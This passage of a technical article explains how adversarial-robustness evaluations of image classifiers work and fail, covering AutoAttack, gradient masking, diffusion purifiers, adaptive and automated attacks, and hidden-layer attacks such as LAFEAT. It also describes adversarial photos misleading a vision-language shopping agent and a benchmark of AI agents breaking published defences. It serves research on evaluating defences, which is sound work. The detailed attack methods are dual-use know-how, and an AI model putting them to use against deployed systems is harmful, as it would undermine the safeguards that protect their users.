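| LOAT | 54.04% | 48.96% | 48.61% | 48.20% |

SDM and AutoAttack both lowered accuracy by about five points more than APGD on three of these networks, so comparing SDM with APGD alone exaggerates its advance. Across these four networks and four more for CIFAR-100, SDM was on average 0.25 points weaker than AutoAttack, and it was stronger only on the two with ordinary adversarial training. The combined version was stronger than AutoAttack on all eight, by 0.25 to 0.54 points.

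SDM's main advantage is that it needs less computation, 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's on these networks. On a Swin-L network for ImageNet at 8/255, a 100-step SDM run took 3.12 hours on one graphics processor and left 29.69% accuracy, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours and left 29.48%. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only one of their six ImageNet networks because it took so long. SDM is useful for quick tests of adversarially trained networks because its results are close to AutoAttack's.

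SDM is less suitable as a general replacement. Users must choose the number of cycles, stages and steps, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new architectures or datasets may need different values. SDM's lead over APGD also disappears at large perturbation limits. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, APGD was stronger at 16/255 and above, although the paper's text describes SDM as the strongest at every limit.

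The comparison with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 also included no networks known to mask their gradients, the kind that AutoAttack's variety of attacks is meant for. All eight networks were adversarially trained. SDM computes its objective from probabilities, so very large logits should make its gradient vanish, as they do with cross-entropy.

### Reading small differences

A lower accuracy from a valid attack is always the better estimate, however small the difference. On CIFAR-100, an attack called MALT reduced the leading network's accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, according to RobustBench. The difference is one test image in 10,000, but AutoAttack had missed an adversarial example for that image, so the lower figure replaced the higher one.

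It is harder to tell whether one attack is generally stronger than another. One attack did better on all eight of the similar networks tested, by an average of 0.41 points, but this advantage may not carry over to other architectures or defences. It can also depend on how many steps and restarts each attack received.

Two attacks can agree closely while both overestimate a network's robust accuracy, because they may miss the same adversarial examples, as PGD and APGD with cross-entropy did on the neural-level-sets network. If SDM and AutoAttack differ by a quarter of a point on an adversarially trained network, that is modest evidence that they have found most of the adversarial examples that gradient attacks can find there. The same agreement would be much weaker evidence on a network that masks its gradients.

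## When does AutoAttack overestimate robustness, and how can one tell?

RobustBench's entry rules are a good guide to where AutoAttack is least reliable. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimization loop before producing an output. Croce and colleagues wrote these rules because such defences often stop the usual attacks without making the classifier much more robust.

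### How the excluded defences defeat a fixed ensemble

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks rely on gradients, so they are ineffective against a defence whose gradients are zero, such as one that rounds pixel values. Both versions of APGD stay near their starting points, and FAB can't estimate where the decision boundary lies. Square Attack still works, but it gets only one run of 5,000 queries per image. BPDA can restore a usable gradient, but the evaluator has to choose a smooth substitute to suit each defence, which is hard to standardize. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone, so excluding such defences probably has little effect on the leaderboard.

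Randomness in a defense interferes with all four of AutoAttack's attacks. The gradient attacks need EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. Square Attack is affected because it keeps a change only if the measured margin falls below the lowest value so far. Suppose the true margin is 2.0, but each reading can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction. If one reading comes out at 1.5, the attack will then accept only changes that read below 1.5. A change that lowers the true margin to 1.8 gives readings between 1.3 and 2.3, and if these are evenly spread, the attack rejects the change four times out of five.

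Some defences run an optimization loop that adjusts the image or the network over many steps before classifying. To get the exact gradient, the attacker has to backpropagate through every step, which may take more memory than the computer has. A small programming mistake can also drop part of the calculation without any error message. Evaluators usually need to design an objective by hand for each such defence. In 2022, Croce and other researchers examined a range of these "adaptive test-time defences" and found that none clearly improved on the underlying fixed network and some weakened it.

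AutoAttack warns when a classifier seems to break one of the three rules. It also warns when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this check because of the k-winners-take-all network, on which Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

### Signs of gradient masking

A defence can mask its gradients without breaking any of these rules. Evaluators therefore look for results that should not occur when an attack is working properly:

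- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack has the same information and more chances to use it. If it does worse, either the gradient misleads it or someone has chosen a poor step size.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has, and the gradient as well. If the gradient makes the attack worse, something is wrong with the gradient.
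- **Accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change anything.** An L-infinity limit of 0.5 is enough for this test, since it lets the attacker turn every picture grey. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that one defence based on error-correcting codes had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5. Their own attack left it with 5% at a limit of 0.031.

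*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests two defences that illustrate these signs. Both compress and decompress the picture before an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it, in the hope that compression removes the attacker's changes. Hyperprior is a neural compressor trained to reproduce the picture closely. CRDR can also fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, so that the result looks like a natural photograph. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 4/255. PGD runs for ten steps, and CRDR is at its most realistic setting.

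| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.76% | 59.80% |
| PGD through the whole defence | 78.84% | 35.88% |
| BPDA, with the identity function in place of the compressor's gradient | 10.94% | 56.36% |
| BPDA, with a second network trained to imitate the compressor | 0.98% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior fails the black-box test badly. PGD with full access to the defence did no damage, while an attacker who didn't know about the defence lowered its accuracy by 30 points. Hyperprior also fails the test with large perturbation limits. It still had 77.84% accuracy after 400 steps at 16/255, a limit large enough to break the other compressors in that test, though not unlimited. Räber and colleagues then replaced its gradient with random numbers, and PGD did about as well. These figures come from PGD, not AutoAttack,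 but APGD and FAB would have used the same useless gradient.

CRDR passes both tests. PGD through the whole defence was the strongest attack in the table, and 400 steps of it at 16/255 reduced CRDR's accuracy to 1.30%. The researchers conclude that realistic reconstructions, not masked gradients, make this defence hard to attack.

### Why passing the tests is not proof

CRDR's own results show that a defence can lose much of its accuracy to a longer attack even after it has passed. On a sample of 5,000 pictures at 4/255, its accuracy was 36.10% after ten steps of PGD and 19.22% after 400. At 8/255, it fell from 24.36% to 6.46%. The warning signs compare attacks with one another, so they can't reveal that every attack stopped too early or used the same poor objective. All the attacks on CRDR used cross-entropy, except one aimed at the compressor itself.

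The gradient may also be partly masked. Räber and colleagues found that the loss around attacked pictures had a standard deviation of 0.05 for the plain classifier and 0.32 for CRDR. They accept that there is some masking but argue that realism doesn't add to it, since CRDR's less realistic setting had a similarly rough loss surface. This is a fair argument about what causes the difference between the two settings, but it is less reassuring about the remaining 19.22%. When they put CRDR in front of eleven leading RobustBench networks, accuracy fell every time, though one would hope that a defence that removes adversarial changes wouldn't lower it.

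Less formal evidence of sound gradients can also mislead. "Ensemble everything everywhere", the defence with random changes and a vote among layers, had looked convincing because its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but believable, and because attacks with large limits produced perturbations that looked to people like features of the target class. Researchers had seen such perturbations on networks that were robust, which suggested that gradients were guiding the attack properly. But Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence and found that gradient masking had made the original tests unreliable. Their attacks reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62% to 11%. They point out that ME-Net, an older defence, also produced interpretable perturbations but had little robustness under attacks designed for it.

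### A front end that hides the gradient

The defences described so far contain an obvious obstacle, such as rounding or random noise. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced strong gradient masking without one. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. This front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which adds the layers' input to their output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained the front end adversarially for at most one epoch at a tiny learning rate, around $10^{-6}$. The trained front end changed the image very little, but PGD almost stopped working.

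They also built randomized ensembles, which choose one of three networks at random each time they classify a picture. The results for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, at a limit of 8/255, show how the two ideas combine.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three networks | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
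| Random choice of three, each with a front end | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, and the random choice does the reverse, so when a model has both defenses, neither attack lowers its accuracy much. AutoAttack evaluates the single network correctly because Square Attack succeeds where the gradient attacks fail (APGD and FAB together left 75% accuracy). On the ensemble in the last row, APGD with EOT followed by Square Attack left 70% accuracy, while BPDA left 3%.

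The gap was wider still when the networks behind the front ends had themselves had adversarial training, at a limit of 2/255:

| Attacks so far | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
| All the gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Square Attack added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Separate test: APGD on the networks without their front ends | 15.2% | 18.2% |

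An accuracy of 90.8% would put the ensemble 17 points ahead of the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench if the rules allowed randomized entries. These tests used only 500 images, but a sampling error of two or three points is too small to explain a gap of more than 70 points.

The attack in the last row used AutoAttack's own APGD and changed only the network that supplied the gradients. Because the front end returns almost the same picture it receives, Boytsov and colleagues attacked the classifiers without it and then fed the altered pictures to the full system. A person who reads the description of the defence can quickly think of this, but AutoAttack has no step for choosing a different network to attack.

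The ensemble also weakens one of the warning signs. After the gradient attacks, Square Attack lowered the single network's accuracy by another 51 points, which is hard to overlook, but it lowered the ensemble's by only 1.6. AutoAttack's "rand" version omits Square Attack, so it can't reveal even that small drop. The other sign was more reliable. In tests of CIFAR-10 networks with front ends, accuracy stayed above zero even at a limit of 1, where the attacker can replace the whole picture.

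Randomness alone did not make AutoAttack overestimate robustness in this study. The test used a randomized ensemble of three different architectures, adversarially trained at 2/255 and without front ends. Accuracy was 64% under PGD without EOT, because a change that fooled one member often failed on another. Under AutoAttack it was 29%, about the same as the members' average when PGD attacked each one separately.

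Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical errors and found none. The recipe worked on every network they tried, across three datasets. They do not explain why so little training hides the gradient so well.

### CLIPure and a missing option in the code

Some overestimates come from the evaluation code rather than the defence. *CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the caption, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. Before this comparison, CLIPure moves the picture's embedding in ten steps towards one it estimates to be more typical. CLIPure-Cos judges typicality by similarity to the neutral caption "a photo of a", and CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model trained on embeddings.

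On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 91.1% accuracy under attack and CLIPure-Diff had 88.0%, compared with 71.7% for the best other purification method in the comparison. The paper reports these as AutoAttack results, but the test used only AutoAttack's two APGD attacks.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues explain the mistake in an appendix. Each purification step follows a gradient, so an attacker who backpropagates through it needs the gradient of a gradient. PyTorch keeps the information for this second calculation only if the programmer turns on the `create_graph` option, and the team had left it off. The attack ran without an error message, but its gradient omitted how the purification steps depend on the picture.

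Square Attack needs no gradient, so the mistake did not affect it. It reduced CLIPure-Cos's robust accuracy to less than 4% on CIFAR-10, while CLIP with no defence kept 4.1%, so CLIPure-Cos had added no robustness. CLIPure-Diff kept 74.6% under Square Attack, but BPDA reduced it to 0.1% (the appendix doesn't name the dataset for this last figure).

Full AutoAttack would have exposed CLIPure-Cos immediately and raised a warning about CLIPure-Diff, though CLIPure-Diff's measured robustness would probably still have been far too high. Another clue in the original results was that CLIPure-Diff scored higher at a limit of 4/255 than at 2/255 on a dataset of car photographs. True robust accuracy can't rise with the limit, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The researchers attributed the increase to the randomness of the diffusion model.

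The appendix is inconsistent about CLIPure-Diff. A table there also gives 94.6% under BPDA with EOT on CIFAR-10, and the closing summary still describes CLIPure-Diff as very robust. The 0.1% figure is the better estimate unless someone finds a fault in the attack that produced it.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purifiers add random noise to a picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into natural-looking images over many steps. The attacker's change is supposed to disappear along with the noise. These defences combine randomness with a long calculation, so they cause two of the problems that RobustBench's rules are meant to avoid.

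The long calculation is mainly a memory problem. Backpropagation normally stores the result of every step, which quickly takes too much memory with a large diffusion model, so evaluators have often used approximate gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) warns that these approximations weaken the attack and can make a purifier look more robust than it is. Its method recomputes intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them all. This gives the attack the exact gradient, and the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of purification steps.

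An exact gradient still applies to only one random draw. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 that found AutoAttack too weak for diffusion purifiers. Following one of them, it uses PGD with 200 steps and averages 20 gradients at each step, or 4,000 backward passes through the purifier per image. However, it compares the purifier with adversarial training using AutoAttack with exact gradients, so that every method faces the same test. If AutoAttack is weaker against purifiers, that comparison favours the purifier.

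Measured robustness can also depend on what the attacker knows. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which random purifiers lost most of their robust accuracy once the attacker knew the random numbers in advance. With the numbers known, the defence is deterministic and the attacker no longer needs EOT. This suggests that much of the purifiers' measured robustness comes from the attacker's uncertainty and little from removing the harmful change. A random purifier may still be useful in practice because, as Hoang and colleagues concede, a real attacker could rarely predict the numbers. Their own purifier uses fixed noise, and they assume an attacker who knows it. They say such a test gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, but that goes too far, since even an attacker with full knowledge may miss adversarial examples that exist.

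The most recent evidence comes from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), in which Lin, Guo and colleagues tested purifiers placed in front of a shopping agent. The agent is a vision-language model that looks at a web page with five products and picks the one it was asked for. The attacker could change the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. For each defence, they compared an attacker who did not know about it with one who optimized the attack through it.

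| Defence | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion purifier (DC-4) | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same purifier with more noise (DC-4+) | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| JPEG compression at quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

The figures are the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly. With so few pages the uncertainty is large, and the range around the purifier's 57.5% runs from 45% to 70%. There is no AutoAttack figure for comparison, and an agent choosing among products differs somewhat from an ordinary classifier. But the gap between the columns has the same cause as the gaps above, because the first attacker ignores the defence, just as a fixed test does not account for whatever is unusual about a classifier.

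DC-4+ seems robust to the informed attacker, but that attacker averaged over only two noise draws per step, while *AMRM-Pure* used twenty. Lin and colleagues rightly call their figures upper bounds. More noise also makes each gradient less reliable, so the 80.8% may partly reflect a weaker attack.

### The case for adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. Most of the corrections above came from such attacks. The strongest argument for them is a 2020 study in which Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the published figure.

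Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the k-winners-take-all network shows how a person can improve on AutoAttack by tailoring an attack to the defense. The network's output is discontinuous, so the gradient at any single point is of little use. They estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and used it for 100 steps of PGD. This reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%, while AutoAttack had left 18.50% on a network of the same design.

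Breaking other defences depended mainly on changing the attack's objective. One classifier tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the picture and measuring how far the logits move. This can expose ordinary attacks, because some stop so close to the decision boundary that a little noise changes the answer, and others go so far past it that noise has less effect than on a normal picture. Tramèr and colleagues altered the picture until its logits matched those of a clean picture from another class, so that it would react to noise as a clean picture does. Accuracy fell to 17% at 8/255, and to 0% when they added EOT. AutoAttack would not have tried this, because all four of its attacks aim only to cause a wrong answer and don't account for a detector.

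A third defence combined several random models, four loss terms for each class and a test that rejected unusual inputs. Its designers had attacked all of these parts at once and found almost no adversarial examples, even with large changes to the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms strongly affected the result. They attacked that term alone, evaded the rejection test by imitating the class scores of clean images, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

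None of the thirteen attacks needed a new technique, and most were simpler than those the designers had tried. But no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses, so the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Their study also contains the best objection to relying on adaptive attacks, which is that the result depends heavily on the skill and patience of whoever designs them. Almost all thirteen papers had already included an adaptive attack, but it was too weak. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking whether it suited the new one. The people with the most time to spend on attacking a new defence are usually its inventors, who would rather see it survive. Results from two adaptive attacks are also hard to compare, since one defence may have faced a better attacker. AutoAttack at least applies the same test to every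 defence. On one of the thirteen, the network that Pang and colleagues trained with a replacement for cross-entropy, it did just as well as the study's tailored attack, leaving 0.00% robust accuracy compared with just under 0.5%.

### Searching for an attack automatically

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, set out to automate at least the routine part of this work. They observed that experts keep combining the same few ingredients, and wrote a program that searches through the combinations. (They named it Adaptive AutoAttack, but it is not the 2022 attack with almost the same name.) The ingredients are of three kinds:

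- attack algorithms with their settings, including PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack and EOT;
- changes to the network that make it easier to attack, either removing a layer or using BPDA on it;
- objectives, targeted or untargeted, computed from logits or from probabilities.

The program first runs APGD with cross-entropy against versions of the network with different layers removed or replaced, and keeps the version whose attacks most often succeed against the original. It then searches for an attack by trying 64 combinations on about 100 images, keeping the best quarter, doubling the number of images and repeating until one combination is left. The next search uses only the images that this attack failed to break. The program normally stops after three attacks.

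Yao and colleagues compared it with AutoAttack on 24 defences. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence had a step without a derivative. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Defence | Limit | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Gowal and colleagues) | 8/255 | 62.80% | 62.79% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled pictures | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
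| Another adversarially trained network, with random rotation added | 8/255 | 49.53% | 41.99% |
| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82% | 11.11% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 63.56% |
| The same network, with a longer time allowance | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Classifier that rejects pictures it is unsure of | 0.03 | 77.64% | 39.54% |
| The same classifier, with eight attacks instead of three | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |

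On five leading adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search changed AutoAttack's figure by less than a tenth of a point. This is useful evidence in AutoAttack's favour, because the search looked for stronger attacks and found only variations on APGD. On ten of the other defences, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 51 points. The network with random rotation had scored 60.04% under AutoAttack before the rotation was added, so the rotation had made it weaker.

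The rows with larger budgets show that automated attacks can also overestimate robustness. With its usual budget, the program would have given a figure close to AutoAttack's 65% or so for the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network. Two independent tests would then have produced similar figures, both almost four times the 17.70% found with a larger budget. The attack that found 17.70% took 38 hours to run, after a search of about 26 hours, while AutoAttack took under three hours.

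This partly answers Tramèr and colleagues. The program matched or beat some attacks that experts had designed. For the classifier that rejects uncertain pictures, the inventors' own attack had left 36.9%, or 31.6% when combined with black-box attacks, and the search left 26.87%. On a defence that detects adversarial examples, the search left 3.07%, compared with 0% for an expert's attack. Yao and colleagues also tried removing the ingredient that was known to break k-winners-take-all networks. The program found another attack, which left 2.31%, compared with 0.16% for the experts. So a search can do much of the trial and error, but it can't invent new ingredients, and Yao and colleagues expect experts to keep supplying them.

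A language model that reads the paper and the code might in principle do that part too. *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that Carlini and colleagues published in March 2025, tests whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. Some of its tasks are defences rewritten as homework-style exercises, and the others use the original code that researchers released. The agent built by Carlini and colleagues broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%.

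The two models ranked in the opposite order on the exercises, so success on tidy examples was a poor guide to success on real research code. Language models have become far better at long programming tasks since early 2025, so 21% should not be taken as the limit of what an agent can do in late 2026. If agents become good at this work, giving every new defence its own attack will take less effort, and a paper that reports AutoAttack alone will be harder to excuse. An agent's failures will still need careful interpretation, because an agent that finds no adversarial examples may have written a poor attack.

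## How does an attack through a model's hidden layers work?

All four attacks in AutoAttack, and every objective in Yao and colleagues' automated search, depend only on the network's output scores. A latent-feature attack changes the input image within the same limit, but its objective also depends on the network's hidden layers. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) suspected that PGD fails against some defences partly because it treats the network as a single function from image to logits. Their attack, LAFEAT, which shares its name with their paper, followed the Latent Attack of 2019.

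### The two halves of a network

A network can be split after one of its hidden layers. The early layers $h$ turn the picture $x$ into features $u = h(x)$, and the later layers $g$ turn those features into logits, so the whole classifier is $g(h(x))$. Features from layers near the input respond to simple textures, and those from layers near the output distinguish complex objects.

APGD's gradient passes through both halves, but it starts from a loss on the final logits. The chain rule splits it into two factors:

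$$\nabla_x L = J_h(x)^\top\,\nabla_u L(g(u), y).$$

The matrix $J_h(x)$ gives how fast each feature changes with each pixel value, and $\nabla_u L$ gives how fast the loss changes with each feature. If $\nabla_u L$ is zero, the whole gradient is zero, even if small pixel changes alter the features a lot.

Suppose a network has a single feature $u$, which starts at 0 and can be moved anywhere between −2 and 2 by permitted changes to the picture. The later layers give the right class a lead of 3 when $u$ is below 1. As $u$ rises from 1 to 1.5, the lead falls steadily to −1, and it stays there for higher values. The output loss is flat at $u = 0$, so APGD has no direction to follow, even though every picture with $u$ above 1.375 is an adversarial example. A small classifier trained directly on $u$ could supply the direction. If pictures of another class tend to have higher values of $u$, that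 classifier's loss rises steadily with $u$, and an attack that increases this loss will push $u$ past 1.375.

An adversarial example needs both early layers whose features change easily when the picture changes and later layers that turn those feature changes into a mistake. For example, suppose another network has two features, with values 1.0 and 0.8, and answers correctly while the first is larger. If every permitted change to the picture raises or lowers both features by the same amount, the attacker can change the features a lot without changing the answer.

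A hidden-layer objective can get around an obstacle to the gradient only if the obstacle lies between the chosen layer and the output. By the chain rule, the objective's gradient still contains $J_h(x)$. If a defence rounds the pixel values before the first layer, that factor is zero, and both the hidden-layer objective and the original one fail unless the attacker adds BPDA.

### Evidence of weak hidden layers

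Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, looked for weakness in the later layers. For each cut, they measured the largest change that ordinary adversarial examples made to any one feature, averaged over the test pictures. They then ran PGD on the features themselves, within a limit proportional to that average. The later layers alone were less accurate under this attack than the whole network was under ordinary PGD. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then recovered in the last few layers.

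A robust network can have fragile later layers if its early layers shrink changes to the input. A function's Lipschitz constant limits how much it can magnify a change in its input, and the whole network's constant is at most the product of the constants of its two halves, $L_f \le L_g L_h$. If the later layers magnify changes up to tenfold but the early layers shrink every change to a tenth of its size, the network as a whole doesn't magnify any change. Kumari and colleagues estimated these constants around test images and found that adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant but had no consistent effect on that of the later layers.

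The hidden-layer test gives the attacker more freedom than changing the picture does. Ordinary adversarial examples might move one feature by 0.5 and most others by 0.05. If the limit for each feature is set at 0.5, the attacker may move every feature by that much, in any combination. Some of those combinations may be impossible to produce with any permitted picture, so low accuracy in this test does not prove that the classifier has adversarial examples that PGD missed.

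Yu, Gao and Xu studied how a disturbance spreads through a network's later layers. They trained a classifier on the 17th layer of a WideResNet and ran ten steps of PGD against that classifier alone, using CIFAR-10 pictures of aeroplanes. The features moved further from their normal values in deeper layers, and the network's final predictions were wrong. But this network had only ordinary training, so PGD on its output would also have caused errors.

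### The Latent Attack

Kumari and colleagues built an attack that alternates between the features and the picture. A 2016 method by Sabour and colleagues had changed a picture until its hidden features resembled those of another picture. The Latent Attack instead computes new target features for each picture:

1. **Find target features.** Starting from the features of the current picture, take $p$ PGD steps that raise the loss of the later layers, and keep every feature within the hidden-layer limit. Call the result $u^*$.
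2. **Find a picture that produces them.** Hold $u^*$ fixed and take $p$ steps that change the picture to bring its features closer to $u^*$. Return the picture to the permitted set after each step.
3. **Repeat.** Compute the features of the new picture and run both stages again, for $k$ rounds in all.

With $U$ as the permitted set of features and $S$ as the permitted set of pictures, the updates in the two stages are

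$$u^{j+1} = \Pi_U\left(u^j + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_u L(g(u^j), y))\right),$$

$$x^{j+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^j - \alpha_x\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x |h(x^j) - u^*|)\right).$$

The second update has a minus sign because it lowers a distance instead of raising a loss. In the first stage, the algorithm takes a fixed number of steps within a fixed limit, although Kumari and colleagues describe this stage as a search for the smallest change that flips the decision.

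The first stage may choose target features that no permitted picture can produce. In the two-feature example, it could choose (0.85, 0.95), which reverses the order of the original 1.0 and 0.8. If no permitted picture has those features, the second stage can only approach them, and in this example the model's answer stays correct. Repeating the stages helps when the target is reachable but far away, because each new target starts from features that a permitted picture has produced.

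The attack also needs the loss of the later layers to have a slope. In the one-feature example, this loss is flat at $u = 0$, so the first stage would get no further than APGD.

Kumari and colleagues' attack worked best at very early layers, the first they sampled on MNIST and CIFAR-100 and the second on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, though, they had found in testing that deeper layers were weaker. Early features are probably easier to reproduce by changing the image, which would explain why attacking the weakest layer did not work best. Even at these early layers, the attack was only about as strong as PGD.

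The printed pseudocode has two errors that matter to anyone reimplementing it. It names the later layers where the method needs the early ones. It also centres the image's epsilon limit on the current adversarial image rather than the original. Followed literally, this could let the changes add up to more than epsilon over several steps. Zhang and colleagues had to correct a similar mistake in their attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere".

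### LAFEAT step by step

LAFEAT attaches a second classifier to a hidden layer and attacks that classifier and the network's own output together. It does not compute target features.

1. **Freeze the network.** Keep its weights and normalization statistics fixed, and switch off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training.
2. **Train a classifier on the hidden layer.** It averages each channel of features over the picture, and one fully connected layer turns the averages into a logit for each class. With 640 channels and ten classes, it has 6,410 numbers to train.
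3. **Compute both sets of logits.** Call the network's own logits $z^o$ and the hidden classifier's logits $z^h$. For each set, compute the margin $\sigma$, which is the right class's logit minus the highest wrong one.
4. **Check for success.** If $\sigma_o$ is zero or less, stop and return the picture.
5. **Rescale and mix.** Divide each set of logits by its margin and combine them with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

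$$z = (1-\beta)\,\frac{z^o}{\sigma_o} + \beta\,\frac{z^h}{\sigma_h}.$$

6. **Ignore a beaten hidden layer.** If $\sigma_h$ is zero or less, the hidden classifier already misclassifies the picture, so use $\beta = 0$ for this step.
7. **Move the picture.** Compute the cross-entropy loss of the mixed logits, take the sign of its gradient with respect to the picture, and make a momentum step. Then return to step 3, for up to $I$ iterations.

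In their published code, Yu, Gao and Xu train the hidden classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). They used the defence's training images, but noticed almost no difference when they used the images under attack instead.

If $s^t$ is the sign of the gradient at iteration $t$, the momentum step is

$$\mu^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(\mu^t + 2\epsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{t}{I}\right)s^t\right),$$

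$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\left(x^t + 0.75\,(\mu^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right).$$

The second line is APGD's momentum rule. With epsilon at 8/255 and 100 iterations, the step size starts at 16/255, falls to 8/255 halfway through and ends at 0.16/255. LAFEAT follows this schedule whether or not the loss is rising, so it has no checkpoints, and it never returns to the best image found so far.

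The first line steps from the running point $\mu^t$, whereas APGD steps from the current picture. The printed algorithm sets $\mu^0$ to zero, which looks like a mistake. On the first iteration, the projection would push every pixel value above 24/255 to the bottom of its permitted range, whatever the gradient. Starting $\mu$ at the original picture avoids this.

The attack uses the hidden classifier only to choose the direction in which to change a picture. The picture counts as an adversarial example only if the original network misclassifies it. For one defence, TRADES, the code saves the finished pictures, clips them again in case rounding has pushed a value past the limit, and runs them through the defence's own evaluation script.

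### A mixing step in numbers

Suppose there are three classes, the first is right, and both sets of logits have equal weight.

| | Right class | Second class | Third class | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output logits | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden-layer logits | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Output logits divided by 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hidden-layer logits divided by 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mix | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

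The mixed logits give probabilities of 0.698, 0.257 and 0.045, and a cross-entropy loss of 0.36. Without the division, the mix would be (2.75, 1.6, 0.65). The output would contribute 1.00 of the 1.15 margin, and the hidden layer only 0.15.

LAFEAT gives the output logits and the hidden-layer logits the same weight, 0.5, but divides the output logits by 2 and the hidden-layer logits by 0.3. The resulting multipliers are 0.25 and about 1.67, so a one-unit change in a hidden-layer logit counts almost seven times as much as the same change in an output logit. Whichever classifier is closer to a mistake has more influence on the step.

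The hidden classifier's influence grows as its margin shrinks towards zero. When the classifier misclassifies the picture, LAFEAT drops it from the attack. Yu, Gao and Xu added this rule because it helped the attack reach its real goal, a mistake at the output, more quickly. The rule also prevents division by a negative margin, which would reverse the order of the hidden-layer logits and make the attack start to repair the mistake it had just caused.

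The division also puts different networks on the same scale. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu (2023) plotted the gap between the two highest logits for three CIFAR-10 defences. The gap was below about 1 for one defence, at most 10 for another, and in the thousands for the neural-level-sets network. They also calculated that, in a two-class problem, the rounding error in the cross-entropy gradient is smallest when the gap is about 1. LAFEAT's division gives both sets of logits a margin of exactly 1.

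### Should the gradient pass through the margin?

The margin depends on the picture, so a program that differentiates the formula as printed will also differentiate the division by the margin. This would severely weaken the attack, because after the division the right class leads its closest rival by 1 for every picture, so shrinking the real lead no longer raises the loss. With two classes, the loss is always 0.313, so its gradient is zero.

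With three or more classes, the gradient can even point the wrong way. For example, consider only the output layer, with logits (4, 2, 1), where the first class is the right one. Dividing the logits by their margin of 2 gives a loss of 0.464. If a step lowers the second logit to 1.5, the margin grows to 2.5, which is bad for the attacker. The loss still rises to 0.512, because the gap between the right class and the third class, after division by the margin, shrinks from 1.5 to 1.2.

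Treating the margin as a constant when computing the gradient fixes this. If the divisor stays at 2, the same step lowers the loss to 0.412, so the gradient no longer points in that direction.

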